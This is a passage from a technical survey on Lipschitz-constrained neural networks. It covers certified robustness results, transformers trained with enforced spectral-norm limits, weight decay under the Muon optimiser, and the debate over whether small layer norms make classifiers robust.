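On CIFAR-10, the network with the best orthogonal layer had 20 more certified images out of 10,000 than the network trained with the penalty. Cayley and LOT did worse than the penalty, but memory limits restricted them to six and two of these layers, respectively, while the others had twelve. Certification needs some control over the Lipschitz bound during training, but a hard constraint was only slightly better than a penalty.

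Training with four million generated images made a much larger difference, raising LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% to 78.1%. However, returns diminish as the training set grows. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

Changing the loss had a smaller effect. Lai and colleagues designed a loss that gives less weight to images whose margins are already large. On ImageNet it raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing how the network reduces the image's resolution added 0.5 points, and BRO layers added another 0.5. At a radius of 108/255, the loss contributed 1.8 points of a total gain of 2.7.

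The path from BRONet to the largest LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern:

| Network | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million weights | 70.6 | – |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 73.2 | 2.0 |
| The same with generated images | 79.2 | 6.0 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 81.7 | 2.5 |

Data account for 6.0 of the 11.1 points and size for 4.5. The remaining 0.6 reflects LipNeXt's design and its different loss. These shares would change if the steps came in another order. The design matters more at larger radii, and at 108/255 the 64-million-weight LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.4 points.

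LipNeXt's way of enforcing the constraint also helped indirectly by making very large networks practical to train. LiResNet's penalty, by contrast, requires estimating the norm of every block during training and, on ImageNet, needed 32-bit numbers. Hu and colleagues did not train a penalised network with LipNeXt's design and size, so it remains unclear whether a penalty could match its accuracy at that scale.

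## Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

The self-attention layer in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture and limited every weight matrix so that a finite bound holds throughout training. With a bound of 10, their language model was much less accurate than an ordinary one. It matched the ordinary model only with a bound of $10^{264}$, which is useless as a certificate of robustness. The limits did, however, let it train without normalisation layers. They also drew on the result that ordinary weight decay strictly limits the spectral norm under the Muon optimiser, so a penalty can act as a hard constraint.

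### Why ordinary attention has no bound

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. Self-attention multiplies this vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by those shares.

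Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that no finite constant limits how fast the output of dot-product self-attention can change. For example, if three tokens are the numbers 0, $s$ and $-s$, and the queries, keys and values equal the tokens, then the first token's scores are all zero, so it weights every token equally and its output is 0. If the first token then moves to 0.01, its output moves to 0.67 when $s=10$, which is 67 times as far, and to 57.5 when $s=100$, which is 5,750 times as far. This ratio grows without limit as $s$ increases.

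The Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs stay within a fixed region, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that it grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. Kim and colleagues proposed scoring tokens by the distance between query and key, which gives a finite bound for texts of a given length. This requires queries and keys to share one weight matrix, which made their model worse. *LipsFormer* (2023) compares only the directions of the query and key vectors, which avoids this restriction.

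### Changes to the architecture

Newhouse and colleagues kept the dot product and limited the size of the vectors instead. They measured a vector by its root mean square (RMS) and a matrix by the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's RMS. This factor is the spectral norm times $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, so for a square matrix it equals the spectral norm.

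Ordinary attention divides each dot product by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query. They divide by $d$. The Lipschitz constant of attention, as a function of its queries, keys and values, is then at most

$$\max\bigl(1,\; \|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\bigr),$$

where the norms are the largest RMS of any value, query and key. If all three are 1, the bound is 1. If all three are 4, it is 16. One change to the input alters the queries, keys and values together, so they also divide the output by three.

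This scaling makes attention less selective. When queries and keys have an RMS of at most 1, every score lies between −1 and 1, so no token can get more than 7.4 times as much attention as another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token can get at most 0.7% of the attention. Larger queries and keys would allow sharper attention but raise the Lipschitz bound.

The residual connections became weighted averages, as in Parseval networks, with a weight of $1/N$ on each block, where $N$ is the number of residual connections. With 24 connections and a Lipschitz constant of 3 for each block, the bound is $(1+2/24)^{24}\approx 6.8$. Ordinary residual connections would give $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, even if each block's constant were 1.

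Newhouse and colleagues also removed the normalisation layers, which can amplify small signals without limit. They replaced the squared ReLU, whose slope is unbounded, with a GELU divided by its maximum slope, 1.1289. Each token's input vector has an RMS of at most 1.

### Limiting the singular values

These changes give a useful bound only if the weight matrices stay small. The table shows how several methods would change a matrix with singular values of 6, 5 and 1. The limit is 4, and the two kinds of decay remove 10% per step.

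| Method | Effect | New singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all of them | 5.4, 4.5, 0.9 |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks the largest | 5.4, 5, 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | Rescales the whole matrix to the limit | 4, 3.33, 0.67 |
| Orthogonalisation | Moves all of them to the limit | 4, 4, 4 |
| Spectral hammer | Resets the largest to the limit | 4, 5, 1 |
| Hard cap | Lowers those above the limit | 4, 4, 1 |

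The hammer does not guarantee that every singular value stays within the limit, because a single training step can push several above it. An exact hard cap is slow to compute, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate it with the same kind of matrix calculation that Muon uses. Errors in this approximation can build up late in training, when the learning rate is close to zero.

Their soft cap avoids this by adjusting its strength $\alpha$ to the learning rate. It changes each singular value $x$ in two steps, first to $y = x-\alpha x^3$ and then to $y+\alpha y^3$. If the limit is 1 and a Muon step can add at most 0.1, the smallest sufficient $\alpha$ is about 0.159, which maps 1.1 to 1 but lowers 0.5 only to 0.498. Rescaling the whole matrix would lower 0.5 to 0.455.

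They compared the methods on about 1,600 small CIFAR-10 classifiers and 800 small transformers trained on Shakespeare's text. With either weight decay or spectral normalisation, Muon reached a given loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW did. In the classifiers trained with Muon, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy. This comparison used a single optimiser and a search over learning rates, decay strengths and norm limits, so it is fairer than most. It suggests that a hard limit can lower the Lipschitz bound with little loss of accuracy.

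### Weight decay as a strict limit

Muon's update $O$ to a weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, whatever the size of the gradient. With weight decay, each step is

$$W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,W+\eta\, O .$$

If the matrix has norm $w$ before the step, its norm afterwards is at most $w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta$. Growth and shrinkage balance when

$$w = w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w=\frac1\lambda .$$

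For $\lambda=0.1$, the limit is 10. At a learning rate of 0.02, a matrix with norm 10 loses 0.02 to weight decay and can regain at most 0.02 from the update. A matrix with norm 12 loses 0.024, so it must shrink. Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (2025).

In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved that if a weight matrix's spectral norm exceeds $1/\lambda$, the excess shrinks by at least the fraction $\eta\lambda$ at every step, and that a matrix within the limit stays within it. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda=2$, and all singular values of its weight matrices fell below the limit of 0.5 within about 400 steps. The limit also held in language models with 100 million and 300 million weights.

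Plain gradient descent with weight decay has no such limit, because its updates grow with the gradient. A steeper loss can therefore hold the weights at a larger norm.

The two optimisers also end up at different solutions. On the loss $(w-3)^2$ again, with its single weight, Muon takes steps of fixed size towards lower loss. For $\lambda=0.1$, the limit of 10 has no effect, and as the learning rate falls Muon settles at 3, the minimum of the loss, while gradient descent with the same weight decay settles at 2.86. For $\lambda=1$, Muon stops at its limit of 1, and gradient descent stops at 2. In this example, weight decay under Muon acts as a constraint rather than a penalty. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that Muon converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions of the constrained problem, but their proof assumes that the noise in the gradients vanishes.

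In real training, the gradients are noisy and successive updates partly cancel, so the norm can settle well below $1/\lambda$. Weight decay still pulls the weights inwards there, as a penalty does. Chen and colleagues tested weight-decay coefficients of 2 and 4, which give limits of 0.5 and 0.25. A more usual coefficient of 0.1 gives a much looser limit of 10, which a matrix may never reach.

The exact limit also depends on how Muon is programmed. Fast versions only approximate the update and may let its norm exceed 1. For their language models, Newhouse and colleagues used a version with an update norm of at most about 1.145, which would raise the limit for $\lambda = 0.1$ to 11.5.

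AdamW has a similar property, but for a different norm. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proved that if AdamW converges when it uses all the training data at every step, no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. This does little to limit sensitivity, because even with a limit of 10 per weight, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can have a spectral norm of 10,000. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the difference in norms may explain why Muon gave lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

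The experiments on fixed norms in language-model pretraining used Muon with weight decay as a baseline, so they partly compared one constraint with another.

### A robustness test on small image classifiers

Newhouse and colleagues tested adversarial robustness on only two networks, both small CIFAR-10 classifiers with three weight matrices and about 45% accuracy on unaltered images. They trained one with Muon and a soft cap of 3 on each matrix, which gave a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1, which gave a bound of 7,618.8.

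On 2,000 test images, the capped network kept more of its accuracy as the $\ell_2$ attacks grew larger. It gave the correct class a lower probability at first, but this probability fell slowly under attack, while the other network's fell sharply.

The comparison is more informative because the networks are equally accurate on unaltered images, so the capped network did not give up accuracy to become more robust. But the networks differ in optimiser as well as in how their weights are controlled, so the test does not show that the cap, rather than Muon, caused the greater robustness. Muon with weight decay would have been the better baseline.

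The ratio between the two bounds, about 500, also says little by itself, because rescaling the final scores could remove it.

Both bounds use the RMS norm. For 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the equivalent Euclidean bounds are 0.87 for the capped network and 435 for the other. With a margin of 0.5, the certified radius would be 0.41 for the capped network and 0.0008 for the other. The capped network could therefore provide usable certificates, but Newhouse and colleagues measured only its accuracy under attack.

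### Language models

The method worked well on a small scale. A transformer with two million weights, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare, reached a validation loss of 1.29 with a Lipschitz bound below 2. A widely used public baseline reached 1.47 with a larger network and more training steps. That baseline used AdamW and may not have been well tuned, so the gain may not come from the constraint at all. The constrained model also needed a lower learning rate in its earlier layers, and Newhouse and colleagues could not explain why.

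They then trained models with 145 million weights on web text, starting from the highly tuned modded-nanogpt code. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the largest single activation, which they measured on a batch of 393,000 tokens for the first and last models.

| Model | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
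|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2 | 103 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 0.7 billion | 34.8 | 71 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

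To match the ordinary model, the constrained model needed both an enormous Lipschitz bound and four times as much training text. An older, less tuned version of the same task needed 8.9 billion tokens to reach the same loss, so the constrained model was slow only compared with the latest code.

The bound grows quickly because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer. When both matrices in a feed-forward block have a norm of 16, the block and its residual connection can multiply the activations by about 10.4. Twelve such blocks could raise the RMS of the activations above a trillion, even without the attention layers. The bound for attention contains the product of two of these norms, so it grows even faster. The largest activation observed was 160, so the network operated far from this worst case.

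A network with small activations can still be sensitive to its input, because a function can have small values and change steeply. Activations can also stay small without weight limits. LipsFormer's largest activation was only 61, although nothing capped its weight matrices during training.

### What the bound certifies

A Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to certify robustness in practice, because even for an input change of 0.001, the model would need a margin of more than $10^{261}$.

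A bound of 10 limits only the RMS change across the scores of all possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an RMS change of 1 still allows one score to change by 224. The bound also applies to changes in the token vectors, whereas someone who edits a text replaces whole tokens. If two tokens have perpendicular vectors with an RMS of 1, replacing one with the other changes the input by an RMS of 1.41, and the bound allows the scores to change by an RMS of 14. The scores in this model have an RMS of at most about 8, because no earlier activation exceeds 1 and the model multiplies its final output by 8. The bound therefore cannot certify any prediction against such a replacement.

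The edit-distance certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues address changes to text more directly, but they apply to convolutional classifiers.

The guarantee is also slightly weaker than the stated limits imply. Spectral normalisation used only two rounds of approximation per step, so the norms of the language models' matrices exceeded those limits by around 10%.

### The value of stable training

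Stability is the stronger argument for constraining transformers. The modified network diverged without weight limits, but with them it trained stably without layer normalisation, query and key normalisation, or a cap on the output scores. The ordinary model, which used these standard measures, also trained stably and needed only a quarter as much training text. At this size, the weight limits therefore replaced the standard measures but did not improve on them.

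Low-precision arithmetic might benefit more. A common 8-bit number format cannot represent values above 448, so it can hold activations of up to 160 without rescaling, but not activations of 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic for many of their matrix multiplications, but left the wider benefits for training and inference to future work.

Later research has mostly pursued stability and faster training instead of certificates. *mHC* (2025) applies a hard limit only to the matrices that mix several parallel residual streams. Their entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1, so the spectral norm of each matrix, and of their product over many layers, cannot exceed 1. This keeps signals from growing as they pass through the mixing matrices, but it does not limit the attention layers.

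Xie and colleagues also tested their spectral sphere optimiser on a model with eight billion weights that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (called experts). The model reached a lower loss with this optimiser than with AdamW or Muon, and it spread the tokens more evenly among the experts.

*Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) limits the spectral norm of the updates in AdamW and several other optimisers. The argument about Muon applies here too, since bounded updates combined with weight decay also bound the weights. The method lowered both validation loss and weight norms.

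*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) proves that a class of transformers with built-in Lipschitz bounds can approximate a broad range of functions with limited sensitivity. The poor accuracy at a bound of 10 may therefore come from the specific architecture used or the difficulty of training it. However, no later work appears to have achieved competitive accuracy on web text with a small bound.

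## Whether small layer norms are what makes a network robust

Shrinking the layer norms of an ordinary image classifier does little to protect it from attacks, and adversarially trained classifiers often have layer norms as large as those of ordinary ones, or larger. One reason is that the product of the layer norms is only an upper bound on the network's sensitivity to input changes, and is usually far above the actual sensitivity. Another is that the bound covers all inputs, while robustness depends only on sensitivity near the images the network has to classify. Both problems become much smaller when training controls the bound directly, so they are a stronger argument against shrinking weights in ordinary networks than against constraints in general.

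### The absolute value as a ReLU network

The bound of $10^{264}$ for a language model is an extreme case of a problem that already appears with one input and two hidden units. Take the function

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first layer multiplies $x$ by 1 and by −1, and the second adds the two results. Each layer has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms gives an upper bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant, but the true constant is 1. The second layer stretches a change most when both hidden units increase together, which never happens because only one of them is active at a time.

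No ReLU network with a single hidden layer can represent this function with a lower product of layer norms. The slope changes by 2 at $x=0$, and a unit with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ can change it by at most $|aw|$. The values of $|aw|$ across the hidden units must therefore add up to at least 2, and the product of the two layers' norms is at least as large as that sum.

If both layers have a limit of one, such a network can compute at most $|x|/2$. Suppose it has to separate a class at 0 from a class at −1 and 1. The score $|x|-0.5$ puts the boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, so every point is 0.5 from the nearest boundary. The limited network can compute only half that score, which has the same boundaries, but its certificates cover input changes of only 0.25.

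The loss grows with the number of turns in the function. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proves a limit for the row-sum norm that holds at any depth. Along a line through the input space, the sum of the absolute changes in slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends, is at most twice the product of the layers' norms. For $|x|$ this total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product is at least 2. For a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns, the total is 20, so the product is at least 10. If the product were 1, a ReLU network could represent this zigzag only with slopes of at most 0.1.

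Huster and colleagues say that the same limit applies to the spectral norm, but their argument assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its row-sum norm. The first layer of the network for $|x|$ is a counterexample, with a spectral norm of 1.41 and a row-sum norm of 1. Adding a second hidden layer can lower the spectral product for $|x|$ to about 1.86, which recovers a little of the loss, while sorting activations avoid the problem altogether.

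They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST, with a penalty on the product of its two layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty at first let the network be certified against larger changes to the images, but then stopped helping and lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The training images showed the same pattern, which suggests underfitting. Extra layers helped only slightly.

The data would allow much better certificates. According to Huster and colleagues, 95% of MNIST images lie at a Euclidean distance of at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class. A function with a Lipschitz constant of about 0.49 could therefore classify all of them correctly under any change smaller than 2.03, though the function in their proof would probably generalise poorly.

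A tighter bound gave better certificates on MNIST. It is the steepest slope over all combinations of active and inactive hidden units. For $|x|$ the possible slopes are 1, −1 and 0, so the bound is 1. The bound can still include combinations that never occur. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, which has slope 1, but its bound is 2 because the combinations include both units being active at once.

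### How loose the bound is in practice

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product bound with the steepest slope they found at actual inputs. For a small classifier with two inputs, the bound was 389. The steepest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 among a million points spread over the whole input region. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the bound exceeded the steepest observed slope by about 40 orders of magnitude.

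The network may be steeper between the images than at the images where its slopes were measured. To look for such regions, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes in a smaller ImageNet network and blended them into a million new ones. The slopes rose by less than a factor of two. Nobody can sample a space of 150,528 dimensions as densely as a two-dimensional square, so the true constant may be higher, but missed steep regions would hardly explain a gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

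Much of the gap between the product of the layer norms and the network's true Lipschitz constant exists before training. In a common random initialisation, each square hidden matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so ten more layers multiply the product by about 33,000. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true constant grows far more slowly. In very wide networks without offsets and with $K$ hidden layers, it is within a constant factor of $\sqrt{1+\ln K}$, which rises only from 1 to 1.84 as $K$ goes from 1 to 11. The product equals the true constant only if each layer's output changes in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and in random networks these directions rarely coincide.

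The product bound can also be loose because it uses only the activation's Lipschitz constant. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound holds for any activation whose constant is 1, so it doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, the product bound is 5.1. Using the fact that each ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1 lowers the bound to 3, because the two terms can't both change the output in the same direction. The true constant is 1, because both units switch on at $x=0$ and the slope is then $3-2=1$.

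Offsets matter too, because they determine which units are active together. Kuang and colleagues constructed networks in which changing only the offsets raises the true constant from zero to the same order of magnitude as the product bound. Any bound computed from the weights alone is therefore the same before and after the change.

### Reducing the norms of ordinary networks

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether smaller layer norms protect image classifiers. They derived exact formulas for the row-sum and column-sum norms of a convolution that account for its step size and the padding at the image's edges. Calculating the row-sum norm of a large layer a hundred times took 0.018 seconds, while two methods for the spectral norm took 255 and 523 seconds.

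Their own method, norm decay, adds the average of the layers' norms to the loss. The gradient of a row-sum norm acts on only one filter at a time, so they average the gradient over recent steps. They compared norm decay with weight decay and with a hard cap on every singular value.

The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for four networks. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. The attack could change each colour value by at most one level out of 255, because all these networks failed almost completely at 4 levels.

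| Network | No control | Weight decay, 0.01 | Cap of 0.5 | Cap of 1.5 | Row-sum decay, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 / 60.2 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 90.0 / 54.1 | 91.8 / 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 94.2 / 43.2 | 93.0 / 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 93.8 / 35.2 | 93.0 / 28.6 |
| RegNetX | 91.8 / 34.8 | 93.6 / 23.7 | 93.9 / 27.7 | 93.0 / 29.0 | 93.4 / 23.2 |

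Weight decay at this strength improved ordinary accuracy in all four networks but made them more vulnerable to attack. The hard cap had less consistent effects. A cap of 1.5 raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack by six points and a cap of 0.1 raised it by seven, but every cap lowered it for VGG-11 and RegNetX. Weaker penalties made little difference. Liang and Huang give one figure per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

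None of these experiments tightly limited the sensitivity of a whole network. In some runs, the batch normalisation layers grew more sensitive as the other layers' norms fell. Liang and Huang then capped the norm of each normalisation layer at 5 while using norm decay on the rest, and accuracy under attack hardly changed. But eight normalisation layers, each with a norm of 5, can together still multiply a change by 390,625. The results are therefore good evidence against moderate norm reductions as a defence, but they provide little evidence about networks with a Lipschitz constant of one.

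### Layer norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang also trained the four networks with three kinds of adversarial training and measured the row-sum norm of every layer. These networks were far more robust than ordinary ones, but their layer norms were similar or larger, and much larger in SENet-18. Small layer norms are therefore not necessary for robustness.

This does not show that the robust networks were more sensitive overall, because batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights before it.

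Some other comparisons do link smaller bounds to greater robustness. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that networks trained with plain gradient descent had smaller Lipschitz bounds than those trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, across all the datasets and architectures tested, and connects these smaller bounds with the networks' greater robustness. The small classifiers that Newhouse and colleagues attacked showed the same association. In both studies, the networks also differed in optimiser, which may have affected robustness in other ways.

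### Sensitivity near the data and everywhere else

The usual argument for small norms is that large layer norms make the network's Lipschitz constant large, that a large constant makes the output change sharply near real images, and that sharp changes there let an attacker alter the prediction. Liang and Huang argue that the first two steps can fail.

The product of the layer norms bounds how much a network can amplify a change in its input, but this bound can be far too high when layers cancel each other. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, one layer computes $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and the next computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The bound is a million, but the output is always zero because $y$ is never negative.

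The second fails when the function is steep only far from any image. The ordinary, or global, Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, while a local one covers only a small region, such as the changes an attacker may make to one image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a network can have an arbitrarily steep step at pixel values near 3 without becoming easier to fool on real images. Liang and Huang used such a step to prove that a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large global constant. Their proof assumes that images of different classes are more than twice the attack size apart.

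Measurements suggest that local sensitivity matters for robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the training methods that made networks smoothest near the data, including adversarial training, also made them the most robust. In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), one measure of local sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was 22.1 for standard adversarial training and 8.9 for TRADES, a variant that also penalises changes in the output under attack. Accuracy under attack was 44.23% for standard adversarial training and 49.39% for TRADES.

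Liang and Huang also argue that a global Lipschitz limit can reduce accuracy. Between 0.5 and 1, the function $1/x$ has slopes as steep as −4, so no function with a Lipschitz constant of one can fit it well. This is a problem when a network has to predict a number, but a classifier can rescale its scores, and Galloway and colleagues note that rescaling does not affect its vulnerability.

### Attacks measured in a different norm

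A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes each by $\epsilon$, the Euclidean length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon \approx 55.4\,\epsilon .$$

A change of 8 levels out of 255 in every value has a Euclidean length of 1.74, over twelve times the radius of 36/255 reported for most certified classifiers. A network with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of one would need a margin of 2.46 to rule out such an attack.

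The protection a spectral limit provides against $\ell_\infty$ attacks depends on how the network spreads its sensitivity over the inputs. Suppose an attacker can change each colour value by 0.01. A score that depends on only one value, with a weight of 1, changes by at most 0.01. A score with a weight of 1/55.4 on each of the 3,072 values has the same spectral norm but can change by 0.55. Random networks are close to this second case. Dirksen and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of random networks with $d$ inputs grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ for $\ell_2$ changes and to $d$ for $\ell_\infty$ changes.

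This mismatch weakens one of Liang and Huang's arguments. They attacked BCOP, a classifier with orthogonal convolutions, using $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8 levels. Its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 8.4%, while the best defences of the time reached 59.5%. BCOP limits the spectral norm, which is the wrong norm for this attack. Liang and Huang treat matrix norms as interchangeable because each is within a fixed factor of the others, but that factor can be 55 for a matrix with 3,072 inputs and outputs, and 170,000 over three such layers.

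But the mismatch does not explain all their results. Row-sum decay controls the right norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but at a strength of 0.01 it made all four networks easier to fool.

### Training against the bound

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, reply that a global Lipschitz constant can certify as much as a local one if the network is trained for it. They proved that for any finite set of points that a classifier can certify with its local constants, another classifier makes the same predictions on those points and can certify them all with its global constant. The second classifier's score rises at a constant rate with distance from the boundary. For example, $x-0.5$ makes the same decisions as $\tanh(10(x-0.5))$, but its slope is 1 everywhere, so its global constant certifies the points 0 and 1 against changes smaller than 0.5.

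The theorem guarantees neither that training will find such a network nor that the product bound will be tight for it. Leino and colleagues tested this with GloRo, which gives the classifier an extra output meaning "not certified". The score for this output is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, under a change of the chosen size, according to the product bound. Training counts an image as correct only if the right class beats this score too, so the network has to widen its margins or lower its bound. These are the Lipschitz constants after training:

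| Dataset | Product bound | Steepest slope found by search | Average near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

The true global constant lies between the first two columns, so the bound is at most about twice the true value. In ordinarily trained networks, the bound was several orders of magnitude larger. The remaining looseness still lowers certified accuracy. Leino and colleagues estimate that using the steepest observed slope instead of the bound would raise it from 58% to 64% on CIFAR-10.

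Kuang and colleagues offer a reason why training tightens the bound. If several square matrices multiply to give the identity, the product of their norms is one only when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Any other choice of matrices computes the same function with a higher bound. Large networks can compute the same function with many different sets of weights, so training can often lower the bound without changing the function much.

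They also tested how much the activation matters by training ReLU networks and networks with sine and cosine activations in the same way, under the same limits on the product bound. On MNIST, the ReLU network's training loss was six times as high as the other network's at a limit of 10, but less than twice as high at a limit of 100. ReLUs therefore hurt training most under tight limits, as the absolute-value example suggests.

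The difference was clearer when networks had to compress MNIST images to 32 numbers and reconstruct them, with a limit of one. The squared error in pixel values was 0.0191 with ReLUs and 0.0133 with sines and cosines. Principal component analysis, a linear method with no activation, did better than the ReLU network, with an error of 0.0172. Sorting pairs of values only matched the linear method. However, Kuang and colleagues did not attack their networks, and on MNIST classification every method had a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% at every limit. Their 2026 results show that a better activation makes the bound easier to satisfy, but not that it improves robustness or generalisation.

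The reply therefore holds for $\ell_2$ certificates. When training rewards margins that are large relative to the bound, small layer norms do provide protection, and the certified classifiers of 2025 and 2026 depend on this. But GloRo achieves this protection without a hard limit on any layer, so it is not specific to hard constraints. The reply also doesn't justify expecting an ordinary network to become robust just because its norms are reduced. It is weaker still for $\ell_\infty$ changes, where Leino and colleagues found the product bound loose and pointed to other certification methods that work better.
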